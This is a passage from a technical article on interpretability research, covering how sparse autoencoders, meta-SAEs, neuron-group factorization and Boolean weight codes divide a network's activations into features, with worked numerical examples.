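Both versions reconstruct every word exactly, but the one with absorption scores better on the first two measures, which TopK and L1 training use. *A is for Absorption* gives a proof for the general case, where a parent feature is present whenever its child is. Among the SAEs it compares, which all reconstruct perfectly, the sparsity loss falls as absorption increases, as long as the child ever occurs. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to splitting and to TopK. A single latent can replace two without error only if their strengths keep the same ratio, here 1 to 0.3. If the ratio varied between occurrences of "short", the SAE would have to make some error or keep both latents active.

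Jin and colleagues base their remedy on the last row of the table, which gives the length of the vector formed by a latent's activations on all 100 words. Adding four words to a latent that is already active on 96 barely changes this length, whereas moving those words' "starts with S" strength to a rarer latent makes that latent's vector much longer. The method adds this length to the training loss, but only for latents with similar directions, so that unrelated latents do not merge.

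Jin and colleagues tested their method on Gemma-2-2B with SAEs of 65,536 latents. Among the methods that kept reconstruction accurate, theirs had the least splitting and absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries so that the first latents must reconstruct the input by themselves, had even less of both, but their reconstructions were somewhat less accurate. Jin and colleagues' method left the scores for the latents' descriptions about the same. This suggests that a good description is little evidence of whether a latent is composite.

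### Counting the bits

If sparsity favours composites, perhaps researchers should choose dictionaries by another measure. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes description length, the number of bits needed to send a network's activations to someone else. The sender first transmits the dictionary, and then, for each input, which latents are active and how strongly. Among dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well, the best is the one that needs the fewest bits in total.

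For example, objects might have one of 10 colours and one of 10 shapes, with all 100 combinations equally common. We ignore the strengths for now. A composite dictionary has 100 entries with one active at a time, so identifying the active entry takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. A factored dictionary has 20 entries, 10 for colours and 10 for shapes. If any two may be active, there are 190 possible pairs, and identifying the active pair takes log₂ 190 = 7.57 bits. If each entry's direction has 1,000 coordinates of 8 bits each, storing it takes 8,000 bits.

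| | 100 combinations | 20 parts, any two | 20 parts, one colour and one shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits for the dictionary | 800,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Bits per input | 6.64 | 7.57 | 6.64 |
| Total for 100,000 inputs | 1.46 million | 0.92 million | 0.82 million |
| Total for 1 million inputs | 7.44 million | 7.73 million | 6.80 million |

The factored dictionary takes 640,000 fewer bits to describe than the composite dictionary, but each input takes 0.93 more bits to encode. The factored dictionary therefore uses fewer bits in total up to about 690,000 inputs, and the composite dictionary uses fewer beyond that. Researchers train SAEs on hundreds of millions of activation vectors or more, so the number of bits needed to describe the dictionary hardly matters in practice.

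The extra 0.93 bits are needed only because the code allows for pairs that never occur. Of the 190 pairs, 90 are two colours or two shapes. If the receiver already knows that every object has exactly one colour and one shape, only 100 pairs remain, each input takes 6.64 bits, and the factored dictionary gives a shorter description for any number of inputs. The parts are a better description here because of a rule about how they combine, which a plain list of 20 directions doesn't contain.

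Strengths complicate the comparison, because sending a second one at 7 bits, the figure Ayonrinde and colleagues use for GPT-2, would take far more bits than the rule saves. But if the strengths of colour and shape are tied, the sender can leave one out. If they vary independently, the composite dictionary can't reproduce both with a single number, so the two dictionaries no longer reconstruct equally well.

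Ayonrinde and colleagues use a similar example to decide when a conjunction should have its own latent. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs, and we encode each latent's on-off state separately. If A and B are independent, two latents take 0.938 bits per input on average, while three latents, for "only A", "only B" and "both", take 0.954 bits. If A and B occur together on 8% of inputs, the three latents need only 0.685 bits and are the better choice. The three-latent version has fewer active latents on average in both cases, so a sparsity criterion would favour it even when A and B are independent.

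The criterion also rules out memorisation. By their estimate, describing GPT-2's activations with an SAE of 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, takes 1,405 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). Sending the raw activations takes 5,376 bits, and using a dictionary with one entry for every possible text takes 13,993. The comparison favours the SAE because it doesn't have to reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the gap is large. On images of handwritten digits, the shortest description used latents that looked like pen strokes. Sparser dictionaries had latents that looked like whole digits, and denser ones had latents that looked like small fragments.

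Description length is a better tie-breaker than sparsity, but it still measures only the activations. It would be the same for the two egg and cube networks, which had identical vectors but used them differently.

### Adding latents to a smaller dictionary

Leask and colleagues compared real dictionaries of different sizes using a method they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already represented, and they call it a reconstruction latent. A reconstruction latent can replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

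Testing every combination would take too long, so they instead counted a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the smallest. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE reconstructed inputs worse when they activated one of these novel latents, so it was missing something that the network represents.

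Adding all the novel latents and then swapping in the reconstruction latents turned each SAE into the next larger one. Both steps improved reconstruction on average. Adding novel latents increased the number of latents active per input, and the swaps reduced it. A larger dictionary therefore covers more of what the network represents, and it uses fewer active latents to describe what the smaller dictionary already covered.

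Some of the reconstruction latents were each close to several latents in the smaller SAE. Those several latents seem to have merged into one, as "blue" and "square" would merge into "blue square". Ordinary splitting, in which one broad latent becomes several narrow ones, cannot alone account for this.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

To test whether latents consist of shared parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the first SAE's 49,152 decoder directions, with each direction as one training example. The meta-SAE was trained to reconstruct each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, and it used about four on average.

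The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that begin with a capital E. The meta-latents for rugby included sports, sports leagues, Ireland, and words that begin with R. Those for the Android operating system included mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities. The meta-latents cover both meaning and spelling, which makes sense for a model that has to predict text.

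The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, far more than we would expect if the directions had nothing in common. In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of the variance in another random direction. But almost half of the variance in the decoder directions remains unexplained, and some of it could be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A model needs that information to recall facts about Einstein in particular.

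Leask and colleagues also tested whether the parts make sense together. They gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the other four options came from random latents, so knowing the general topic would often be enough. The test would have been harder if the wrong options had come from similar latents, such as one for Max Planck when the correct answer was Einstein.

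The strongest evidence for shared parts is that the meta-latents, which are the parts of the large SAE's latents, resembled the latents that a smaller SAE learned directly from the network's activations. The smaller SAE had about as many latents as there were meta-latents. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from the smaller SAE, and then retraining the encoder, made the reconstructions only slightly worse. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a list that is both complete and made of indivisible entries, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

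### Penalising latents that come apart

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains the two SAEs together, so that the meta-SAE can influence the first one. Training alternates between them. The meta-SAE learns to rebuild the main SAE's current directions, and then the main SAE takes some training steps with an extra penalty for each direction that the meta-SAE rebuilds easily. If *e* is the distance between a latent's direction and the meta-SAE's version of it, that latent's penalty is

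exp(−*e*²/σ²)

which is 1 for a perfect rebuild and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. A hundred colour-shape combinations would be easy to rebuild from 20 parts, so they would incur a high penalty.

Levinson trained these SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents in the main SAE and 1,800 in the meta-SAE, and compared the best of nine settings with an ordinary SAE:

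| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Average co-occurrence of two latents | baseline | 7.5% lower |
| Average interpretability score | 0.230 | 0.248 (7.6% higher) |
| Reconstruction error | baseline | 9.3% higher |
| Increase in the model's prediction loss | 2.5% | 3.1% |

Co-occurrence is the absolute correlation between whether one latent is active and whether another is, averaged over all pairs. The interpretability score measures how well a language model, given a latent's description, can distinguish a real example from an altered one. The score runs from −1 to 1, and guessing scores 0. The last row is the percentage by which GPT-2's loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces GPT-2's activations.

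These gains are small but unlikely to be noise, since four ordinary SAEs differed from one another much less in co-occurrence. However, only 51.6% of the matched latents had higher interpretability scores with joint training. The individual examples are also mixed. The ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", which scored 0.727. Joint training produced one for "too" meaning excess, which scored 0.681, and another for "too" meaning "also", which scored 0.174. The separation by meaning seems right, but both latents scored lower than the one they replaced. This split also differs from breaking "Einstein" into parts, because it separates two uses of a word instead of finding what several latents share.

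At the highest weight, the penalty backfired, leaving co-occurrence about 3% higher than in the ordinary SAE and raising reconstruction error by 13% to 20%. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing directions apart even when their similarity reflects real structure in the data. On Gemma 2 9B, the setting used for GPT-2 Large raised the interpretability score by 8.6%, but those SAEs had not finished training, and Levinson treats the result as evidence only of the direction of the effect.

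### The atomic reply

Peng and colleagues argue for a unique list of atoms, but accept that SAEs learn combinations of them, which they call molecules. They attribute molecules to the SAE having too few latents, or too few that can be active at once. In their example, a "pet" atom is present whenever "dog" or "cat" is. If the SAE has one latent for these three atoms, the best choice is mostly "pet" with a little "dog" and "cat" mixed in. If it has two, the best choices are "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", so no latent responds to all pets, and "pet" seems to have split. With three, the SAE can represent "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately, as long as two of the latents can be active at once.

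Theorem 3 formalizes the last case for many families, each with one parent and two children, where exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. If a family is common enough compared with everything the dictionary has no room for, the SAE will have one latent for the parent and one for each child, each active on nearly the same inputs as the parent or child it represents. The condition has the same form as in Theorem 2, except that each family needs three latents.

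The theorem does not promise the original directions, because within a family they are no longer unique. Let *a* be the parent's direction, present at strength *s*, and *b* the child's, present at strength *t*. For any number *r*,

*sa* + *tb* = (*s* + *rt*)*a* + *t*(*b* − *ra*)

If *r* is positive, both versions are active on exactly the same inputs, but the child's direction changes from "dog" to "dog minus some pet". The choice matters when editing the model, because deleting the second version would also change how much "pet" remains.

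If *r* is −1, the same equation gives absorption. The child's direction becomes "dog + pet", and the parent's strength becomes *s* − *t*, which is zero whenever the two strengths are equal. Theorem 3 excludes this by assuming that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent. In those cases *s* − *t* would be negative, but an SAE's activations can't be. So the theorem explains how a parent can avoid absorption when strengths vary enough, but it doesn't cover families in which the strengths are equal.

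Peng and colleagues tested the prediction on their two embedding models with three hierarchies: the first letters of inputs, the geography of cities, and biological species. For each category, they chose the latent and threshold that best identified its members, then measured accuracy on new examples. SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents had the highest average accuracy at every level of all three hierarchies, so the largest dictionaries had not lost the broad categories.

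Some parents disappeared and came back on the way. This is how often the best latent for "begins with a" in the Gemini SAEs was active on four groups of such inputs:

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate latents covered "ab", "ap" and "as", and their directions included part of the general "a" direction. The largest SAE had latents for each of these groups and one for all of them. The directions also overlapped less, with the median cosine among latents for prefixes beginning with "a" falling from 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the one with 131,072.

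But the larger SAEs also had more active latents. The SAEs with up to 4,096 latents used 32 at a time, those with 8,192 to 32,768 used 64, and the two largest used 128. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared. This suggests that the parent had split because too few latents could be active, and that its return was not simply due to a larger dictionary. The result still supports the molecular model, in which a shortage of either total or active latents produces molecules. Before concluding that a feature has no latent of its own, researchers can try allowing more latents to be active.

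The same model offers an explanation for polysemantic latents. One latent in the SAE with 4,096 entries was active on texts about mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Peng and colleagues described its direction as a mixture of latents from the largest SAE, each responding mainly to one of these subjects. They also found 114,762 pairs of latents in the largest SAE that behaved like parent and child, including "Potatoes" and "Hash browns" under "Food".

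These decompositions treat the latents of the largest SAE as atoms, so they cannot show that those latents are indivisible. Training a meta-SAE on the latents' directions would be a more direct test. If Peng and colleagues are right, those latents should decompose much less than the "Einstein" latent did. The "Einstein" latent came from an SAE with about 42 latents active on each input, which may have been too few.

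The reply also gives no method for finding the right number of active latents, which probably varies from one text to another. Without that number, a missing parent could mean that the network has no such feature or that the SAE was allowed too few active latents to represent it. The hierarchy tests also don't cover properties like colour and shape, which can combine without either being a special case of the other.

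Even a dictionary that recovered every parent and child would not show whether the network uses them separately or in combination. If a later layer responds only to the molecule "pet + dog" and never to "pet" separately, the molecule would be the feature.

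## Features as patterns over shared neurons

Researchers construct an SAE's latents after a network has been trained, but the network itself computes with the neurons in its MLP layers. If features share these neurons, each feature could be a pattern of strengths over them.

Few features seem to have a dedicated neuron. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) compared a random sample of latents from an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet with every neuron in the preceding MLP layers. For 82% of the latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. If these latents correspond to neurons at all, they probably correspond to combinations of several.

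### Seven features in seven neurons

Suppose a layer has seven neurons and seven features, and each feature uses three neurons:

| Feature | Neurons |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4 |
| B | 2, 3, 5 |
| C | 3, 4, 6 |
| D | 4, 5, 7 |
| E | 1, 5, 6 |
| F | 2, 6, 7 |
| G | 1, 3, 7 |

Each neuron serves three features, so we cannot identify a feature from one active neuron. If neuron 1 is active, the feature could be A, E or G. But any two features share exactly one neuron, so each feature's full set of three neurons belongs to it alone.

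An active feature adds 1 to each of its neurons. A later neuron detects a feature by adding up that feature's three neurons and checking whether the sum is at least 3. If only A is active, its sum is 3 and every other feature's sum is 1. If A and B are both active, each has a sum of 4, and the five absent features have sums of 2. If a third feature is also active, the absent features reach 3 as well, so all seven appear to be active.

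The reading is therefore reliable only when at most two features are active, so sparsity is important. If each feature is active on 30% of inputs, independently of the others, an absent feature is read as present 26% of the time. At 10% the rate is 1.6%, and at 5% it is 0.2%. Going from 10% to 5% cuts the errors by a factor of seven because an error requires three features to be active at once.

The amount of overlap also matters. With seven neurons and three neurons per feature, the options are:

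| Most neurons that two features may share | Features that fit | Other active features that can cause a false reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | None can |
| 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 35 | 2 |

More overlap makes room for more features, but then fewer of them need to coincide to cause an error.

The errors here come from reading only three neurons at a time. When *k* features are active, a present feature's sum is *k* + 2, an absent feature's sum is *k*, and the total over all seven neurons is 3*k*. Subtracting a third of that total from a feature's sum gives 2 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. This works because the layer has as many neurons as features. In superposition, features outnumber neurons, so no set of weighted sums can recover every combination, and the network has to rely on sparsity.

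Training can produce codes that represent features as patterns over shared neurons. In one toy network that Elhage and colleagues trained, four neurons represented six features. One neuron seemed to separate the important features from the unimportant ones. Each important feature also used two of the other three neurons, and each unimportant feature used one of them.

### Finding the patterns in a language model

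In a real model, researchers have to discover the patterns. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, do this with semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF). They run texts through a model and record one MLP layer's activations in a matrix *A*, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. They then look for two matrices whose product is close to *A*:

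*A* ≈ *ZY*

Each column of *Z* represents a feature by its strength on each neuron. Each column of *Y* lists how much of each feature is present at one token. For the seven-neuron code, each column of *Z* would contain three ones and four zeros, and *Y* would show which features were active on each input.

The strengths in *Z* can be negative, but the amounts in *Y* cannot, so the method can add a feature to an activation vector but never subtract one. This tends to produce features that look like parts of a whole. The algorithm starts from random numbers and alternates between solving for the best *Z* with *Y* fixed and adjusting *Y* with *Z* fixed. At each step, it keeps only the largest 1% of the strengths in each feature by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer, so each feature keeps 143 of them.

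The two matrices also help with interpretation. *Y* shows which tokens a feature was built from, so researchers can name the feature from those. Each neuron *j* writes a fixed vector *v*ⱼ into the residual stream, so a feature with strengths *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on writes

*z*₁*v*₁ + *z*₂*v*₂ + …

and this shows which words the feature makes more likely.

To find what features have in common, Shafran and colleagues factorize *Z* itself into a smaller number of broader features, and then repeat this. They tried it on GPT-2 Small with sentences about dates and times, reducing 400 features to 200, then 100, then 50. Features for single days merged into features for the middle and end of the week, and those merged into one for days of the week in general.

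This reverses the feature splitting that happens in SAEs. Shafran and colleagues suggest that splitting may reflect how the model builds specific features out of shared neurons, and not just be a side effect of SAE training. However, asking for fewer features forces some to merge, so only the particular groupings are informative. The other hierarchies that Shafran and colleagues show are hand-picked examples, and in one of them the merged features had similar grammar but different meanings.

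### Monday to Sunday

Shafran and colleagues tested this more directly with features for the days of the week. For each pair of features, they counted how many of the strongest neurons were the same. The seven day features shared many neurons with one another and few with randomly chosen features. The Saturday and Sunday features overlapped more with each other than with the other five, and each day's feature also had some neurons that no other day's feature had.

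They then gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that" and amplified either the neurons common to all seven days, which they call the base, or the neurons exclusive to one day. They measured how much this changed the logit of each day's name. A logit is the model's score for a possible next token, and raising it by 1 multiplies the token's odds by about 2.7.

| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Average change for the other six days |
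|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −0.8 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −2.7 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −3.1 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.4 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.3 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −1.2 |

Amplifying the base raised all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0, so it promotes days without favouring any one much. The exclusive neurons pick out the day, sometimes more by lowering the other days than by raising their own. The two exceptions to this lowering were Thursday's neurons, which raised "Wednesday" by 0.6, and Saturday's, which raised "Sunday" by 0.7.

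In the seven-neuron code, A and B share neuron 2 only to save space. The days seem to share neurons because they have something in common, and Olah calls this kind of sharing composition. A list of seven separate features would omit what the days have in common. Suppressing all of Tuesday's neurons would also weaken the features for the other days.

But Shafran and colleagues report changes only for the names of days, so the base might also promote months or other words for time. They also amplified the groups separately, so their results don't show what the base and Tuesday's neurons do together. And amplification shows that neurons can promote a word, but not that the model normally uses them this way. If it does, deleting the base should harm the model's predictions for all seven days, while deleting Tuesday's exclusive neurons should mainly harm its predictions of "Tuesday".

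A broader test used 873 sentences about everyday objects and their parts. For each broad feature, Shafran and colleagues collected the ten tokens that each of its narrower features promoted most, and checked how many were among the broad feature's top 50. The average was 46% in Llama-3.1-8B and 37% in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 5% and 0% for randomly chosen features. Random features are an easy comparison because the second factorization approximates each narrow feature as a sum of broad ones, so we would expect broad features and their narrower features to have similar effects anyway.

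### Neuron groups compared with SAEs

Shafran and colleagues compared 100 SNMF features per layer with latents from published SAEs and from small SAEs with 100 latents, which they trained on the same sentences as SNMF. A language model described each feature, then wrote some sentences that fit the description and some that did not. More than 75% of SNMF features responded more to the sentences that fit. SNMF features separated the two groups of sentences about as well as the published SAEs or better, and better than the small SAEs.

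To test steering, the researchers amplified a feature while the model continued "I think that". Another language model then rated the text's fluency and how well it expressed the concept, each from 0 to 2. On the combined ratings, SNMF did better than both kinds of SAE in every layer they tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, which finds a direction by comparing a model's average activations on sentences with and without a chosen concept.

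SNMF did have an advantage on this test, but its steering was weak. In Llama-3.1-8B, its best layer had an average combined score of 0.45 out of 2. The small SAEs were also a poor comparison, because they were trained on only 200 sentences and many of their latents never became active. The published SAEs had enough training data, but the researchers sampled their latents at random, whereas SNMF's features came from sentences written to illustrate 20 chosen concepts. SNMF's features may therefore have been easier to express in a short continuation.

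SNMF is also untested at the scale of a full dictionary, since the largest factorizations had 500 features. Barez and colleagues find that SNMF can compete with SAEs on small evaluations, but that there are still few systematic comparisons at large scale.

### Reading Boolean features from the weights

SNMF finds patterns in activations, so its results depend on the texts that researchers choose. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) look for patterns in the weights instead. They study small networks that have learned Boolean formulas, such as "(*x*₁ AND *x*₂) OR (*x*₃ AND *x*₄)", where each input is 0 or 1. The features are the clauses, which in this example are "*x*₁ AND *x*₂" and "*x*₃ AND *x*₄".

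A single neuron can compute an AND:

ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

A clause is 1 if both its inputs are 1 and otherwise 0, like the blue-egg detector from earlier. A neuron can compute it only if both inputs have positive weights into that neuron. The inputs to a clause therefore have to share neurons, and their weights into those neurons show a common pattern of signs. Adler and colleagues call such a set of neurons a feature channel, and the pattern is the feature's code.

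A clause usually uses several neurons and shares some of them with other clauses. Suppose *x*₁ AND *x*₂ uses neurons 1, 2 and 4, while *x*₃ AND *x*₄ uses neurons 2, 3 and 5, like features A and B above. Each neuron adds up its inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. The output detects a clause when the activations of that clause's three neurons sum to at least 3.

| Inputs equal to 1 | Activations of neurons 1 to 5 | Sum for *x*₁ AND *x*₂ | Sum for *x*₃ AND *x*₄ |
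|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁, *x*₂ | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 |
| *x*₁, *x*₃ | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₁, *x*₃, *x*₄ | 0, 2, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 4 |

In the second row, neuron 2 becomes active even though neither clause is complete, because it receives one input from each. But the clauses' other neurons stay off, so neither sum reaches 3. Adler and colleagues argue that networks tolerate shared neurons in this way, because using several neurons for each feature makes any one of them less important.

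Adler and colleagues used the signs of the first-layer weights to recover formulas that trained networks had learned, without examining activations or training an SAE. The networks had learned overlapping codes. The researchers suggest that this is because there are many more ways to build a formula with overlapping codes than without them, so training is more likely to find an overlapping solution. This could be one reason polysemantic neurons arise even in networks with enough neurons to avoid them.

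### How far these codes can scale

The number of neurons limits how many codes can fit before errors become common, as in the seven-neuron example. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) studies how this limit grows for a network that uses random overlaps to compute the AND of every pair of *m* inputs. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and turns on when at least two of them are active. The network reads the AND of a particular pair by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both inputs. Other active inputs will turn on some of these neurons, but if few inputs are active at once, they will rarely turn on most of them. The number of neurons needed grows roughly as *m*^(2/3), whereas one neuron per pair would require *m*(*m* − 1)/2.

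Computing features this way still takes far more neurons than representing them. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of problems, a network needs at least on the order of √(*m* log *m*) neurons to compute *m* features. Representing them can take as few as log *m*. For a million features, ignoring constants, that is about 3,700 neurons compared with 14.

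These formulas describe growth and are of little use for estimating the size of a real network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, quotes a bound for pairwise ANDs that grows as (log₂ *m*)⁸/ε², where ε is the permitted error. For a million inputs, the numerator alone is about 25 billion. With an error of 0.1 and a constant of 1, the bound is 2.5 trillion neurons, more than the 500 billion needed to give each pair its own neuron.

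Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested the prediction that a network with more neurons should have less interference even if it has no more weights. They split each neuron in two, gave each half a different part of the original's input connections, and removed enough small weights to keep the total number of weights the same. Two clauses with four inputs each can collide in a neuron only if all eight inputs are connected to it. If each connection has a one-half chance of remaining, all eight remain connected 1/256 as often per neuron. With twice as many neurons, the expected number of collisions falls to 1/128 of the original number.

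On a formula with eight clauses, a network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting its neurons at random raised accuracy to 88.7%, and splitting them so that each clause's inputs stayed together raised it to 99.4%. The original network had clear codes for only four of the clauses, while a network with twice as many neurons had them for all eight.

Kong and colleagues also split neurons in image classifiers, including some that classify ImageNet photographs using features from another trained model, and this improved their accuracy. The improvement is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't show that these networks use codes like those in the Boolean networks. Nobody has a list of the clauses that an image classifier computes, so its codes can't be checked against a known formula. Adler and colleagues tested networks with up to four outputs and a toy vision task with one-dimensional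 images. They left deeper networks for later work, and Kong and colleagues did the same with transformers, so it remains unclear whether the method could recover features from a language model's weights.

### Is a pattern more than a direction?

A pattern over neurons is also a direction in activation space. In the seven-neuron code, A is the direction (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) similarly describes decoding a feature spread over several neurons as finding the right linear combination of them. So the component account can include every column of *Z* in its list. It could also describe the days with eight entries, one for the base and one for each day's exclusive neurons.

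A plain list of directions leaves out which neurons the features share. In the seven-neuron code, any two features have a cosine of 1/3, so by angle, A is equally related to all the others. But if neuron 2 stops working, A, B and F each lose a third of their signal, while C, D, E and G lose nothing. Predicting this requires knowing the patterns as well as the angles between them.

An MLP's computation also depends on having neurons as its coordinates. Normalisation aside, we could rotate the coordinates of the residual stream and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, and the network would compute the same thing. This generally fails inside an MLP, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. The AND of *x*₁ and *x*₂ depends on both inputs reaching the same neuron before it applies its ReLU. The pattern therefore helps explain how the Boolean networks compute the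 feature, which is a good case for the structural account in those networks.

Even there, the particular neurons do not identify the feature. If we swapped neurons 4 and 6 along with all their connections, the network would be unchanged. Two training runs could also compute the same clause with different codes. In each case, the clause's inputs must meet in a shared set of neurons, and the output must read those neurons together. The specific code implements the feature in one network, much as a set of memory addresses implements a variable in a program.

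The evidence is less settled for language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement. This suggests that neurons are sensible parts to use, although *Scaling Monosemanticity* found them much harder to interpret than SAE latents. SNMF's steering scores were also higher when each feature kept 1% of the neurons than when it kept 5% or 10%. However, the scores varied widely between features, and sparsity might help in any basis.

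Researchers could test this by rotating the activations at random before running SNMF and keeping 1% of the new coordinates. If the features steered the model just as well, SNMF's success would not depend on the neurons. If the scores fell sharply, that would be good evidence that the model builds its features from groups of neurons.

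## Two sets of features in the same activations

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues that a layer of a network can have two correct lists of features at once, because different circuits may use different lists. Most attempts to list a network's features assume that each layer has only one correct list, even if researchers can't yet tell which it is.

Bushnaq disputes the part of the linear representation hypothesis that treats an activation vector as the sum of all its scaled feature directions. He argues that this doesn't follow even if every feature is a single number that circuits can read by projection. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, similarly split the hypothesis into a claim about how a network stores features and a claim about whether a linear readout can recover them.

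### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Bushnaq imagines a language model with 1,000 animal features, such as "elephant", "giraffe" and "parrot", that are rarely active. Each has its own direction, but all the directions lie in the same 50-dimensional part of activation space. Fifty attribute directions, for properties such as size, furriness and length of tail, span those same dimensions. Each animal is therefore a particular combination of attributes:

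elephant = *w*₁ × size + *w*₂ × furriness + … (fifty terms)

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every direction has length 1 and that the attributes are perpendicular to one another. The squares of the fifty weights then add up to 1, so a typical weight has a size of about 1/√50, or 0.14, and can be positive or negative.

Some circuits in this model read the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions. One might connect furry animals with allergies, and another might use the size direction for houses or economies.

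When the text mentions an elephant, the activation vector in this part of the space is the elephant direction itself. A circuit that projects it onto "elephant" reads 1, and a circuit that projects it onto "size" reads 0.14. A dictionary could describe the same vector in several ways:

| Dictionary | Strength of "elephant" | Strength of "size" | Vector that it rebuilds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals | 1 | not listed | elephant |
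| 50 attributes | not listed | 0.14 | elephant |
| All 1,050, at the strengths that circuits read | 1 | 0.14 | 2 × elephant |
| All 1,050, at half strength | 0.5 | 0.07 | elephant |

The animal features and the attribute features each reconstruct the whole activation vector, so adding both sets at the strengths the circuits read gives twice the vector. Halving every strength corrects the sum, but the circuits don't read the halved values, such as 0.5 for "elephant" or 0.07 for "size". A better encoder can't solve this, because no set of strengths can both match what the circuits read and add up to the original vector.

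The halved dictionary also makes the circuits hard to follow. In a graph of the model's computation, half of the elephant circuit's reading would come from the "elephant" entry and half from the fifty attributes, at about 0.01 each. With only the animal list, the elephant circuit has one connection but the size circuit has a thousand small ones. With only the attribute list, the size circuit is simple, but a circuit that combines "cat" with "space" to suggest rainbows needs fifty connections just to recognise the cat.

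Sparsity would favour the animals. If only one animal appears at a time, each input activates one entry in the animal list and fifty in the attribute list, so the animals would be the atoms in Peng and colleagues' sense. This is right for circuits that look up facts about elephants, but it leaves out the features that the other circuits use.

### Is "elephant" really a feature?

Several people who discussed the example with Bushnaq thought that the attributes were the only basic units. On this view, "elephant" is like the "red triangle" latent, a frequent combination that a good dictionary would break up. Bushnaq replied that even if we call the attributes basic, some combinations of them have their own circuits, which a graph drawn only in attributes would hide. Neurons are even more basic, but describing the whole network in terms of them would leave it just as hard to understand. The comparison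 with "red triangle" seems right only if no circuit reads "red triangle" as a whole.

A related objection is that the model can't represent an elephant with arbitrary attributes. Suppose "tiny" is the opposite direction to "size". An ordinary elephant has 0.14 of size, so it reads −0.14 on "tiny". If the model adds "tiny" at strength 1 to "elephant", the elephant and "tiny" circuits both read 1 − 0.14 = 0.86, which is probably good enough. But the interference accumulates, so after adding seven attributes at full strength, all contrary to what elephants are like, the elephant circuit would read only about 0.01. And if an elephant and a rabbit had the same value for every attribute, they would have the same vector.

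Bushnaq accepts that there is a limit, but notes that features with random directions in fifty dimensions would interfere about as much. He also suggests a version of the example in which the animals occupy 100 dimensions, with fifty for attributes and fifty in which each animal has a random direction as its label. The model can then distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes.

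A dictionary of labels and attributes can rebuild every vector in this version. But if the label and the attributes contribute equally and a circuit reads the whole elephant direction, its reading of 1 consists of 0.5 from the label and 0.01 from each of the fifty attributes, so the graph is still untidy. Reading the whole direction is also more effective, because reading only the label would give a signal of 0.71 instead of 1, with about the same interference from other animals.

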